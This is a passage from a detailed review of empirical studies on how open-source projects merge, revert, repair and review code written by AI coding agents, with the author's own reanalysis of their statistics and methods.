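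Peralta and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that refusals greatly overstate agents' errors. Maintainers surely refused some bad code without saying why. Among refusals with a visible reason, agent failures account for 53%. As a share of all refusals, agent failures vary widely by agent, at 48% for Codex but 24% for Devin. Devin's low merge rate may therefore partly reflect how people used it.

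Watanabe and colleagues found even less explanation. Of 92 refused Claude Code pull requests, 64% had no feedback. The most common stated reason, at 12%, was that the team had solved the problem another way. Five pull requests existed only to trigger the project's automated checks, so nobody had meant to merge them. Only one was closed explicitly because of distrust of AI-written code, and the contributor withdrew it.

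The projects' reasons for merging are no clearer. Of the 364 merged pull requests that Peralta and colleagues read, 79% were merged without any visible revision in response to feedback. In 15%, the agent made changes that a reviewer had requested, or the reviewer committed fixes directly. These revisions often added missing tests or made the code follow the project's conventions. Such a pull request counts as a success for the agent in the merge rate, although the reviewer did part of the work.

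### Changes over time, and newer agents

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found no statistically significant change in the rate at which projects merged agent pull requests as they gained experience with them. They divided the time between each project's first and latest agent pull request into four equal parts. The adjusted merge rate was 65.4% in the first part, then 63.7%, 68.2% and 67.7%. The rate for people's pull requests stayed between 84% and 86%. Each part could last days in a project that had just adopted an agent and months in another, which could hide a real trend.

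Acceptance rates did change for some agents and tasks. Pinna and colleagues found that Devin's merge rate rose from about 60% to 80% over 32 weeks, even as it took on more new features, while the other agents' rates held steady. In the Python projects, acceptance of new functions rose and acceptance of tests fell. A reviewer in one of those projects told Devin twice to leave a file alone, but later merged another of its pull requests with hardly any discussion. Devin may have improved, or people may have become better at instructing it.

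All these rates describe agents from 2025. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues stopped collecting data on 20 November 2025, and the *CodeHealth* study, from October 2026, still takes its pull requests from AIDev. The surge in agent pull requests on GitHub came later, with newer models. Better models should raise merge rates, but the rates could fall again if many people submit code without checking it.

GitHub's platform totals allow a crude estimate of the share of pull requests merged in 2026. Projects merged 1.3 billion over the year, which is roughly 70% of the total if the number of new pull requests stayed near its March level in the months before March and then rose steadily to its September level. That would mean acceptance has not collapsed, but the figure mixes human and agent work and includes private repositories.

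## Reverts, rewrites and defects after agent code is merged

Projects can still revert, rewrite or fix a pull request after merging it. So far there is no clear sign that projects replace agents' code sooner than people's, but there is some evidence that agents' code needs more bug fixes. These findings depend heavily on how researchers decide whether a later change is related to an earlier one.

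### Reverts within 90 days

Kraishan (2026, *Not All Agents Are Equal*) compared 33,596 agent pull requests from AIDev with 4,027 human ones, all from December 2024 to July 2025. For each merged pull request, Kraishan took the file it had changed most, collected the commits to that file over the next 90 days, and flagged any whose message looked like a revert.

| | Merged pull requests followed | With a flagged revert | Odds ratio against people |
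|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% | 0.50 |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% | 0.90 |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% | 1.00 |
| Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% | 1.10 |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% | 1.31 |
| People | about 3,000 | 11.5% | 1 |

The odds of a revert are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. They are 6.1 / 93.9, or 0.065, for Codex and 11.5 / 88.5, or 0.130, for people, which gives an odds ratio of 0.50. Only Codex and Devin differed significantly from people.

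Kraishan concludes that agents differ more from each other than from people, and the revert figures support this. The pooled revert rate for all five agents is about 7.7%, well below the human rate, but it mostly reflects Codex, as the pooled merge rate does. Without Codex, it is 13.0%, slightly above the human rate.

The agents themselves may not cause these differences. The human pull requests come from 810 projects, and only 9,750 of the agent pull requests come from those same projects. Since Codex alone contributes 17,756 pull requests to the revert comparison, at least 8,000 of them must come from projects with no human pull requests in the study. A developer working alone with Codex may respond to a bad change by asking for another one, without ever writing the word "revert".

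The method also doesn't identify whose change a revert undid. If an agent adds Denmark to the web shop's shipping function, and a month later a maintainer reverts somebody else's discount code in the same file, the agent's pull request counts as reverted. If the maintainer instead rewrites the agent's code by hand, the pull request counts as untouched.

*Who Finishes the Job?* paired merged agent pull requests with bug fixes that changed the same files within 30 days, then checked whether each fix repaired the earlier change. This was true of only 263 of roughly 2,500 pairs. Matching by shared files may also make Kraishan's revert rates too high for both agents and people. Codex's files received slightly more later commits than people's did, so its low revert rate isn't simply due to less activity in those files. Even a correctly matched revert doesn't necessarily indicate a defect. *When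 AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) notes that such signals can also come from a redesign.

### Security patterns and review times

Kraishan also searched the added lines of 8,933 pull requests in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript for text patterns linked to eight kinds of security weakness. At least one pattern appeared in 2.9% of agent pull requests and 4.6% of human ones. Passwords and keys written directly into the code accounted for much of the gap, appearing in 0.9% of agent pull requests and 2.2% of human ones.

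The agents again varied widely, from 1.6% for Cursor to 9.5% for Claude Code. But the median Claude Code pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for people, so there was far more text in which a pattern could appear. The difference between each agent and people was negligible per added line.

Code that matches a pattern may not be defective. Kraishan's first pattern for path traversal, a flaw that lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder, also matched ordinary import lines, which inflated the count about 150-fold until he corrected it. A made-up password in an example can match too. Patterns also fail to catch faults caused by missing code. If the web shop doesn't check who is cancelling an order, there is no suspicious text to find.

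Claude Code's pull requests waited a median of 12.6 hours for a first human review, while the other agents' medians were between one and four hours, perhaps because Claude Code's were much larger. Copilot's received the most human reviews, an average of 3.6 each. Kraishan had review records for 51% of Copilot's pull requests but only 5% of Codex's. The review times cover only agents, so they can't be compared with those for people's pull requests.

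### A churn score that favours large changes

To measure how much later work a merged change needed, Kraishan used this formula:

churn = 100 × follow-up commits to the most-changed file ÷ lines changed in the pull request

Claude Code had the lowest median score of any group, at 0.5 compared with 5.3 for people. But the score is the number of follow-up commits per 100 lines changed, so a larger change scores lower for the same number of commits. Three follow-up commits give a score of about 0.6 for a 495-line change (100 × 3 / 495) and 5.8 for a 52-line change.

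Those sizes are the actual medians for Claude Code and people, so the scores can be roughly converted back into commit counts. A score of 0.5 on 495 lines corresponds to about 2.5 follow-up commits, and 5.3 on 52 lines to about 2.8. The raw counts agree with this estimate, since the difference between Claude Code and people was negligible before Kraishan divided by size. Copilot's good result is better supported, because its files received the fewest later commits even without the division.

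Some adjustment for size is reasonable, because people have more to change in 500 new lines than in 50. But the formula counts the lines in every file of the pull request, while it counts follow-up commits to only one of those files. In a twenty-file pull request, the lines in the other nineteen files lower the score no matter what happens to them later. The formula also counts a commit that corrects one word the same as one that replaces the whole file.

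In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) applied Kraishan's churn measure to their own sample of AIDev projects. Once they gave each project its own baseline, no agent's churn differed significantly from that of people.

### Functions removed within days

Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, reached a less favourable result by tracking whole functions and classes, 7,338 added by agents and 8,089 added by people. Projects later removed 7.33% of the agents' (about 540) and 4.10% of the people's (about 330). Among those removed, the median time to removal was 3 days for the agents' and 34 days for the people's.

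Low churn and early removal can both be true, because the measures respond to different events. Suppose an agent and a person each have one change merged into the web shop:

| | Lines changed | Functions added | Later history | Kraishan's churn | Functions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 495 | 20 | One commit deletes two functions after three days | 0.2 | 10% |
| Person | 52 | 2 | Three commits adjust both functions | 5.8 | 0% |

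The agent has a better churn score but a worse removal rate. The two studies' results also depend most on different agents. The very low churn score is Claude Code's, which has the fewest pull requests in AIDev. Codex has the most, so it dominates Pham and Ghaleb's pooled figures, but in Kraishan's data its churn was about the same as people's.

Pham and Ghaleb attribute the early removals to agents' larger share of documentation and tests, which change quickly. In one documentation change to Microsoft's Azure toolkit for Python, a new function lasted two days.

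The dataset may explain more of the gap. Pham and Ghaleb appear to have looked for later changes only in the pull requests they had collected. AIDev includes the agent pull requests its makers could detect, but only about eight human ones per project. If a developer deletes a colleague's function in a pull request outside that sample, the function will still appear to survive in the data.

Their figures for files suggest that they missed many human changes in this way. They found later modifications to 14.4% of the new files from agents and only 3.4% of those from people. In an earlier study, Rahman and colleagues used projects' complete commit histories and found that 88% of the source files in human pull requests changed again by the end of 2025. The 3.4% figure covers only new files, but that can hardly account for such a large difference. The contrast between 3 and 34 days is therefore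 weak evidence that agents' functions are worse.

### How long individual lines last

That earlier study, *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), followed each of 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 projects for at least five months. The researchers used Git, the software that records a project's history, to find the last commit that contained each line. By the end of 2025, projects had changed or deleted 28.0% of the lines written by agents and 34.5% of those written by people.

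The main comparison uses a hazard ratio, which is the rate at which agents' unmodified lines are changed divided by the same rate for human lines. Within the same project, the ratio was 0.83, so agents' lines changed at a 17% lower rate. It was 0.69 for Codex and 0.75 for Copilot, while Devin's 0.96 was not significantly different from 1. Cursor and Claude Code had ratios well above 1, but they contributed only 44 and 31 pull requests, too few to support a conclusion.

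These figures give every pull request equal weight. Rahman and colleagues show why this matters with a hypothetical project with 100 human pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, which somebody reformats a week later, and the other 99 add ten lines each, which nobody changes. The share of human code that changed is 91% when every line counts equally, but 1% when every pull request does. In the real data, the difference between agents and people was no longer significant when every line counted equally.

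None of the study's analyses found that agents' code as a whole changed sooner than people's. In the first two weeks, projects changed 12.0% of Devin's lines, 8.3% of the other agents' and 9.6% of people's. This is evidence against the fear that maintainers quickly have to replace what agents write. It doesn't prove that the code is good, because a line can also survive when nobody uses it or has found its fault yet.

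In their later reanalysis, Rahman and colleagues ran 88 versions of the comparison, changing how they tracked, counted and compared the lines. As a group, code from Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code lasted longer than code written by people in 24 of 44 versions, showed no significant difference in 19 and changed sooner in one. The favourable results were mostly due to Copilot.

Devin's results depended much more on the method. A single pull request contains 41.7% of its lines, and the project later changed only 4.8% of them. Across all projects, Devin's hazard ratio is 0.90 when each line counts equally and 1.56 when each block of adjacent lines does. Lines in the same project also often change in the same commit. When the researchers ignored this, 15 of 22 comparisons across projects showed Devin's code changing significantly sooner. When they allowed for it, only three did, about as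 many as chance would produce. Comparisons within projects showed no difference, but only 31 projects had code from both Devin and people, too few to detect anything but a very large difference.

In individual projects, the share of lines that developers changed can be much higher for either agent or human code. In wandb/weave, they changed 17% of the lines written by supervised agents and 93% of the lines written by humans. In lyqht/mini-qr, they changed 73% of the agents' lines and 1% of the human ones, although the agents had added only 30 lines there.

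### Bug fixes in newer code

All these comparisons use pull requests from July 2025 or earlier. OpenAI released Codex on 16 May 2025, so the Codex results cover roughly its first eleven weeks. The mix of agents has also changed since then. Between January and June 2026, Devin opened pull requests in only 6 of the 215 projects that Rahman and colleagues studied. Over the same months, projects across GitHub merged about 76,000 pull requests from Jules, an agent that AIDev doesn't cover.

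In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) tracked every line added to 182 projects between May 2025 and May 2026, identifying agents by the names and signatures on commits. Agents' lines changed at a rate 11% higher than people's, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the raw data, more of the agents' lines survived (76%, compared with 66% of people's), partly because they were newer and had had less time to change.

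The reasons for the changes differed more. Agents' lines underwent corrective changes (bug fixes, security fixes and reverts) at a 49% higher rate than people's. The 95% confidence interval runs from 5% to 112%, so the size of the difference is less certain than its direction. The absolute gap is small. After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's.

It can be hard to tell whether a commit fixes a bug. Xia and Miller relied mainly on file types and words in the commit message, and asked a language model about unclear cases. In their reanalysis, Rahman and colleagues found that keyword rules had counted a commit with the message "fix: update PHP SDK code style to fix failing workflow" as a repair, although it only restyled the code.

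Rahman and colleagues also repeated Xia and Miller's comparison on their own, older data. Agents' code had a 32% lower rate of corrective changes than people's when the changes were labelled by keyword, and a 37% higher rate when language models labelled them. Neither difference was significant. After correcting for labelling errors, they found that about a quarter of the commits that changed earlier code fixed a defect, whether agents or people had written that code.

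*Who Finishes the Job?* reports a result in the same direction as Xia and Miller's. Within 30 days, 3.68% of merged agent pull requests needed a verified fix, compared with 2.34% of human ones. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent pull requests. Codex had the highest rate, 5.5%, despite its low revert rate in Kraishan's study. Its users may prefer repairing a faulty change to undoing it. But the researchers looked for fixes only among AIDev's pull requests, so they probably missed a larger share of the fixes made by people than of those made by agents. Since people make most of the fixes to human code, this would exaggerate the gap between agent and human pull requests.

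*To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) found that bug fixes made up 11.7% of later commits to files that agents had created, compared with 16.8% for files that people had created. The lower share doesn't necessarily mean that the agents' files had fewer bugs, because developers also added features to them more often, which reduces the share of commits that are bug fixes.

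The same sampling problem affects estimates of who repairs agents' code. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, the agent that wrote the code also opened 69.6% of the verified fixes. Rahman and colleagues, using complete histories, found that people made 87.7% of the commits that changed agents' code for any reason. In Xia and Miller's newer data, agents made close to half of the bug-fix changes to agents' lines, so maintainers still made more than half and had to review at least some of the rest.

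Xia and Miller also found that agents' code changed relatively more often in projects that merged more pull requests without review. For each additional 10 percentage points of unreviewed merges, the hazard ratio was about 6% higher. This is consistent with reviewers catching problems before the merge, but the result was only just significant, and the six project characteristics in the model together explained 6% of the variation. In their other project-level result, which is also a correlation, repairs made up a larger share of the next month's commits when agents had written more of the code.

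### Warnings that stay in the code

Many faults never lead to a bug report, so Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, looked for them with static analysis. They ran the same checks before and after each of 302,579 commits marked as involving an AI tool, in 6,299 projects with at least 100 stars. They counted a warning as new if it appeared only after the commit and on a line the commit had changed.

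About 9% of the commits introduced at least one warning, for a total of 484,366 warnings. Code smells accounted for 89% of these, and the most common was the catch-all error handler. Claude Code added one to the web-archiving tool ArchiveBox that silently ignored any failure to load a file, and somebody fixed it within hours.

Of the 464,900 warnings that Liu and colleagues could trace, 22.7% were still present in the latest version of the project. The share was similar for warnings less than three months old (21.3%) and more than nine months old (22.8%). This may mean that developers remove most warnings soon or not at all, although the older warnings also came from different tools and projects than the newer ones.

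Some warnings may have disappeared because developers deleted the whole file rather than fixed the problem. Liu and colleagues also scanned every branch of each project, so some warnings may come from code that was never merged. Those would count as gone, which would make the survival rate for merged code look too low.

Not every warning points to a real fault. Two of the researchers checked 99 warnings and judged about 86% to be valid, but a valid warning may concern only an unused variable. Some warnings reveal real bugs. In Intel's camera library librealsense, Copilot replaced a number with a named constant that it never defined, and the program crashed on that line until a maintainer added the definition three weeks later. Other warnings flag code that is dangerous only under certain conditions. In the network tool hysteria2, Copilot wrote a command in a way that could let an attacker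 run their own commands if outside input reached it. The command was fixed text, so there was nothing yet to exploit.

The study has no human comparison group, so it can't show whether 22.7% is high. AI-marked commits also removed 439,817 existing code smells, slightly more than the 432,748 they added. But they added about three security warnings for every two they removed.

Xia and Miller compared the security of code written by agents and by people with Semgrep, one of the checking programs that Liu and colleagues used. They found that agents introduced 14% more warnings per changed line of source code than people did, and 51% more high-severity warnings. But Semgrep assigns severity by rule rather than by matching line, so a harmless fixed command can receive the same rating as one an attacker could exploit.

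## Projects before and after they adopt AI tools

A project can become harder to work on even if nobody reverts an agent's changes, and developers may spend the hours they save on writing code reviewing it instead. Several research groups have therefore compared whole projects before and after they adopted an AI tool. They generally find more code after adoption and, in most analyses, more complexity. The gain in speed sometimes lasts only a month or two, and it is often unclear whether the code got worse or there was just more of it.

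Simple before-and-after commit counts are a poor guide to the effect of AI tools. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) covers 11 projects that adopted OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. Commits rose in all ten that weren't copies of OpenHands. The median rise was 223% in projects with a substantial history and 5,483% in those with six or fewer earlier commits. The paper presents these figures only as descriptions, because gaps in its data can inflate them substantially. Even with complete data, the rise might not be due to the agent. A project with six commits has hardly begun, and its owner may have installed the agent because a lot of work was about to start.

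### Difference-in-differences

To measure a tool's effect, researchers need an estimate of what would have happened without it. A difference-in-differences study takes this estimate from similar projects that didn't adopt the tool. Suppose the web shop adopts an AI editor, a comparable project doesn't, and a static-analysis program counts the warnings in both:

| | Warnings before | Warnings after | Change |
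|---|---|---|---|
| Web shop (adopts the editor) | 200 | 300 | +50% |
| Comparison project | 100 | 120 | +20% |

Warnings in the comparison project, which didn't use the editor, rose by 20%, from 100 to 120. If the web shop's warnings would also have risen by 20% without the editor, they would have gone from 200 to 240. The web shop has 300, so the estimated effect is 300 / 240, or 25% more warnings. Most of the studies below do this calculation with logarithms, which turn percentage changes into differences: (log 300 − log 200) − (log 120 − log 100) = 0.223, and e^0.223 = 1.25.

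The result depends on the parallel trends assumption, which is that both projects would have changed at the same rate without the editor. Nobody can test this directly, but researchers can check whether the two groups moved alike in the months before adoption. Even if they did, the assumption fails when the shop's owners adopted the editor just as they began a big rewrite. The estimated effect of the editor would then include the effects of the rewrite.

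### Cursor: a short gain in speed

In *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), He, Miller and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University applied this method to 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. They searched GitHub for the configuration files that Cursor users can store in a project, and dated adoption from the first commit that touched one. Most of the projects adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025. The median project had three contributors and 51 stars, so the results mainly describe small projects. A configuration file shows that somebody tried Cursor, but not how much anyone used it.

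The researchers matched each adopter with up to three projects of similar age and recent activity in the same main programming language, for a total of 1,380 comparison projects. They used the months without Cursor to estimate each project's usual level and the general trend across projects, then predicted how the adopters would have developed without Cursor and compared this with what happened. Before adoption, the two groups' trends did not differ significantly. Many people in the comparison projects probably used Copilot or ChatGPT, so the study estimates the effect of adding Cursor to existing habits, not of using AI for the first time.

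In the first month, adopters added nearly four times as many lines as expected and made 55% more commits. In the second month, commits were still 14.5% above the expected level. After that, neither measure showed a significant gain.

The increases in warnings and complexity lasted longer. On average after adoption, projects had 30% more static-analysis warnings and 42% more cognitive complexity, a score that estimates how hard code is to follow. Nested conditions like those in the shipping function raise this score. Code duplication did not change significantly. In a sample of the warnings, most of the increase was about style and upkeep. Projects gained about 21 more naming warnings a month than before Cursor, but only about two more logic errors and two more security warnings.

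### More code or worse code

The warnings and the complexity score are totals for the whole codebase, so both rise as a project grows, even if the new lines are as good as the old ones. He and colleagues say their main models adjust for lines of code, but they also fitted models of month-to-month changes that control for size more strictly. In these models, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings but raised complexity by 9%. The researchers conclude that larger codebases explain much of the increase in warnings, but that code written with Cursor was also inherently more complex. Their evidence that the code itself got worse is therefore mainly the rise in complexity, which is much smaller in these models than the headline 42%.

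Even the main estimates depend on the statistical method. When He and colleagues repeated the analysis with a method that estimates the effect separately for each month's group of adopters, warnings fell by 10% and complexity by 4%, but neither change was statistically significant. They suggest that the monthly groups, many with fewer than 100 projects, were too small to reveal a real effect. Small groups can't be the whole explanation, because the 95% confidence intervals reach only about +14% for warnings and +20% for complexity, so they exclude both main estimates. The researchers also note that the method handles changes in project size and activity differently, and they advise caution about the quality results. Adopters added more lines of code under every method.

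The study also found that, in its monthly models, a project whose complexity doubles adds fewer lines the following month. It reports a drop of 64.5%, but this appears to be an arithmetic slip, since the coefficient of −0.718 implies 2^−0.718 = 0.61, a drop of 39%. Either way, complexity would have to more than quadruple to cancel Cursor's estimated boost, so rising complexity can't explain why the gain vanished after two months. Developers may instead have lost interest in Cursor, since the gain in speed persisted in months when they were still editing its configuration files.

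### Autonomous agents

A follow-up study, *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026), examined projects that had received at least ten agent pull requests and treated the first one as the start of adoption. It separated 401 projects with no sign of an earlier AI editor from 117 that already used one. Commits rose by 36% in the first group and by a non-significant 3% in the second. Agents therefore seem to have increased commits mainly in projects where they were the first visible AI tool.

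*A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) then divided the same projects by whether they contained AI configuration files, such as a list of coding rules. Among projects that had not used an AI editor earlier, complexity grew about twice as much in those without these files as in those with them.

| Adopters | Lines added per month | Warnings | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
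| Cursor | +29% | +30% | +42% |
| Agents, no earlier AI editor | +77% | +18% | +35% |
| of these, without AI configuration files | +48% | +24% | +53% |
| of these, with AI configuration files | +69% | +14% | +27% |
| Agents, after an AI editor | −6% (not significant) | +19% (not significant) | +43% |

In the table, complexity did not rise most in the projects that added the most lines, so more code can't be the whole explanation. Projects with configuration files added more code than those without, but their complexity grew less. Projects that already had an AI editor added no more lines than expected, yet their complexity rose by 43%.

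The last row is weaker evidence than it looks. This group had only 73 comparison projects, and its complexity was already significantly higher than theirs two months before the first agent pull request, so something other than the agent was probably already raising it. Agarwal and colleagues call such early differences concerning, though they don't see a sustained trend.

The benefit of configuration files is also uncertain. If the two complexity estimates are treated as independent, chance could explain the gap between them. Projects with the files were also more popular, with a median of 174 stars compared with 55, and may have had stricter reviewers or better models. The researchers checked for the files at the end of the study, so some projects may have added them only after they began using the agent. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues therefore present the result as a hypothesis for others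 to test. Writing a few rules takes little effort, so a maintainer who already uses agents might reasonably try it anyway.

### Architecture in Java projects

Larsen and Moghaddam (2026) separated the amount of code from its quality more explicitly in *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*. They followed 74 Java projects that adopted agentic tools and 77 that didn't, from six months before adoption to six months after. In each monthly version they counted architectural smells, which are faults in how a program's parts depend on each other, such as two packages that each need the other, so that nobody can change either alone.

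The adopters' code grew 12.8% more than the comparison projects' code, while their number of smells rose by a non-significant 1.1%. The number of smells per thousand lines therefore fell by 6.7%. Larsen and Moghaddam warn against calling this an improvement, because the rate fell only because the amount of code grew, not because there were fewer smells. Still, the new code seemed to add fewer smells than its size would suggest, at least within six months. The result is less certain for large projects, which were the most likely to drop out because the analysis program ran out of memory. Under the most pessimistic assumption about the missing projects, the fall in smells per thousand lines is no longer distinguishable from zero.

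This doesn't necessarily contradict the Cursor study. An agent can write a tangled function without creating a new dependency between packages, so complexity can rise while the architecture stays the same.

Larsen and Moghaddam also argue that Cursor's code was worse per line because warnings rose by 30% and lines by only 28.6%, but comparing those percentages can't show whether the code got worse. The first refers to all the warnings in a codebase, and the second to the lines added in a month. If a project with 20,000 lines adds 1,286 in a month instead of 1,000, it ends that month only 1.4% larger than it otherwise would have.

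### Pull requests to 294 popular projects

The studies so far measure code that projects accepted, but *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examines code submitted for review. The title compares AI submissions to a denial-of-service attack, which overwhelms a server with requests. The researchers collected 1.2 million pull requests sent from 2023 to 2025 to 294 active projects with at least 5,000 stars each. They removed accounts whose names marked them as bots, which would exclude agents such as Devin.

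The study had no group of projects untouched by AI, so it compared 2025 with a forecast. A Bayesian structural time series model estimated the usual level and variation of each weekly measure from 2023 and 2024 data, then projected that measure into 2025 with a range of uncertainty. The estimated effect is the difference between the actual figures and the projection.

| 2025 compared with the forecast | Pull requests per week | Merge rate |
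|---|---|---|
| All contributors | +6.8% (about 520) | −1.1% |
| Returning contributors | +6.9% (about 497) | −3.5% |
| One-time contributors | +5.8% (about 25) | −18.2% |

The percentages in the last column are relative changes. In absolute terms, the merge rate for one-time contributors, who sent a project only one pull request or issue, was about nine percentage points lower than expected, at around 40% instead of roughly 50%. This is the study's clearest sign of trouble, and it fits maintainers' complaints about strangers who submit AI-written code and never return.

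The numbers are small, however. One-time contributors sent only about 5% of the pull requests. The 25 extra a week across the sample amount to one more per project every 12 weeks. Because the merge rate also fell, the number left unmerged rose by about 50 a week, or one more per project every six weeks. These averages are far from a denial-of-service attack, though some projects may have received far more.

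One project, Kibana, may also account for much of the overall increase. Kibana, a data-visualization tool from the company Elastic, received an average of 364 pull requests a week in 2024 and 545 in 2025, a rise equal to about a third of the 520 extra pull requests.

The merge rates in the table don't fit together well either. Returning and one-time contributors make up the whole sample, and both groups grew at similar rates. The overall merge rate should therefore have fallen by at least as much as the returning contributors' rate did, but the estimated overall drop is only a third as large. The researchers modelled each rate separately, which may explain the mismatch.

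A forecast can't show why 2025 was different. Afroz and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't observe who used AI and that platform growth or other changes could have played a part. When they tested the method by pretending that the change had come in January 2024, they found a false effect for issues but not for pull requests, which suggests that issues were already changing before 2025. The number of issues then fell 8% below the forecast, although they had expected AI to increase it.

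A lower merge rate could mean that the pull requests got worse, or that reviewers had less time for each one. The study didn't examine the code, so it doesn't show which explanation is right. It also ends in December 2025, before most of the growth in agent pull requests that GitHub reported for 2026.

### Early versions of GitHub Copilot

Two studies of GitHub Copilot in 2021 and 2022 looked more closely at how AI affects code reviewers. At that time, Copilot suggested code as a developer typed and couldn't open pull requests by itself, so the results are evidence about an earlier kind of tool.

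*The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development* (Song, Agarwal and Wen, 2024) used GitHub's own records of Copilot use to compare projects that used it with projects that never did. Copilot was associated with 5.9% more merged pull requests, both because more people contributed and because each contributed more. The time needed to agree on and merge a contribution rose by 8%, and discussions grew longer and involved more people. Even so, the number of contributions merged promptly increased overall. The delay grew most for peripheral developers, who contribute occasionally and know the project less well. These figures do not show that the code got worse, since more proposals and more people commenting would also lengthen discussions of good code.

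Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, couldn't see who used Copilot. Its 2021 preview officially supported only five programming languages, so they compared 1,660 Microsoft-owned projects in those languages with 1,095 in others, such as Java and C. Projects in the supported languages added 17.7% more lines and received 4.3% more pull requests. Contributors also made 2.4% more follow-up commits for a given number of pull requests, which the researchers interpret as a sign of technical debt. But lines grew much more than pull requests, so a typical pull request was probably over a tenth larger. Larger changes usually need more revision, so the extra rework doesn't show that the code was worse per line.

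In the study's best-known result, core contributors (the quarter of people who had made the most commits before Copilot) reviewed 6.5% more pull requests and made 19% fewer commits. The least active quarter made 43.5% more commits. Xu, Medappa and colleagues conclude that newcomers' AI-assisted code drew experts away from their own programming.

The sizes of these changes make that explanation doubtful. The researchers estimate that each core contributor did about 10 more reviews a year and made 164 fewer commits, so each extra review would have had to displace about 16 commits. Regression to the mean is another likely factor. People selected for an unusually busy year tend to slow down afterwards, and people selected for a quiet one tend to speed up, with or without Copilot. A comparison with equally active people working in other languages would cancel this out, but the published equations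 don't make clear whether the researchers made one. Song and colleagues, who could see which projects used Copilot, found that core developers' contributions grew more than those of peripheral developers. Review work may plausibly have shifted onto core contributors, but this evidence for it is weak.

### Figures from companies that sell measurement tools

Companies that analyse software teams' activity report similar tensions. Faros AI reported in *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2025) that teams with high AI use merged 98% more pull requests, while review times rose by 91%. Afroz and colleagues cite a 2025 report by GitClear, *AI Copilot Code Quality*, as evidence of less code reuse and more churn, which GitClear defines as lines changed again within two weeks. Both companies sell tools for measuring engineering work, so they benefit when customers worry about AI's effect on it. Most of their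 data also comes from private company code, where reviewers are paid colleagues of the submitter.

The longer review times Faros AI found could result just from there being more pull requests to review. GitClear measures churn as a share of the code, so a larger volume alone wouldn't raise it. But GitClear compares different years and doesn't separate AI-written lines from human ones, so anything else that changed in those years could have contributed to the rise in churn.

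## Controlled experiments on speed, mergeability and maintainability

Studies of existing projects can't fully separate the effect of an AI tool from the habits of the people who choose it. Experiments reduce this problem because researchers decide who may use AI, or whose code a reviewer or developer receives. In one experiment, maintainers rejected many agent patches that had passed automated tests. In another, people took about as long to extend AI-assisted code as other code, though the sample was too small to rule out a moderate difference. Agents do somewhat worse when they build on agents' code than when they build on people's. The effect of AI on experienced developers' speed has become harder to measure because many of them no longer want to work without it.

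### Patches that pass the tests but not the review

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked four active maintainers to review 296 agent patches as they would review ordinary pull requests. Two work on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest. The patches addressed 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real GitHub issues that grades patches with automated tests. Five models from 2024 and 2025 wrote the patches, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or an agent had written a patch. Apparently 265 of the 296 had passed the tests, and METR used the other 31 to check whether the tests were rejecting good patches.

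Maintainers also disagree with each other about human code, so METR had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, although they rated the patches, on average, as 90% of the way to being mergeable. METR therefore divided the agents' merge rates by 0.68, so that a model whose patches were accepted as often as the human ones would score 100%.

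The agents' average test pass rate was 34.9 percentage points higher than their merge rate before this correction and 24.2 points higher after it. The correction divides the merge rate by 0.68, which raised it by 10.7 points, so the uncorrected merge rate *m* was about 23% (*m*/0.68 − *m* = 10.7).

| Out of 100 issues | Agent patches | Human patches |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the automated tests | 58 | 100 |
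| Maintainer would merge | 23 | 68 |
| Same, divided by 0.68 | 33 | 100 |

Maintainers accepted about 39% of the agent patches that had passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human ones. METR says that even after the correction, maintainers would not merge roughly half of the test-passing agent patches, but these averages put that share a little above 40%.

The gap has a standard error of 2.7 points, which doesn't include the uncertainty in the 68% acceptance rate for human patches. With only 47 of those patches, the true rate could plausibly lie between 55% and 81%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points. The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, so that figure may partly reflect the reviewer's strictness.

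The maintainers could give three main reasons for refusing a patch: it didn't solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was too low. A patch with any of these faults can still pass the tests. Suppose the test for the web shop's undercharged heavy parcels checks the price of a 25-kilogram order to Sweden. An agent could correct the Swedish price but leave the same fault in the Norwegian one, solving only half the problem. It could convert the order's weight to grams, which fixes the price but prints the wrong weight on the packing slip. Or it could get every price right but duplicate the project's price table.

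Review adds requirements to those in the tests, so fewer patches will pass review than pass the tests, unless the tests wrongly reject valid patches. OpenAI warns that tests taken from pull requests can do this because developers wrote them to check one specific change. METR found this problem in only one of the 27 issues it checked, which is too rare to close the gap between the share of patches that pass the tests and the share that pass review.

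Compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 produced fewer patches that failed the tests and more whose only fault was code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved on code quality, while GPT-5 was substantially weaker at it than Anthropic's models. METR found weak evidence that merge rates were rising more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer significant when the analysis included only models that were the best available at their release.

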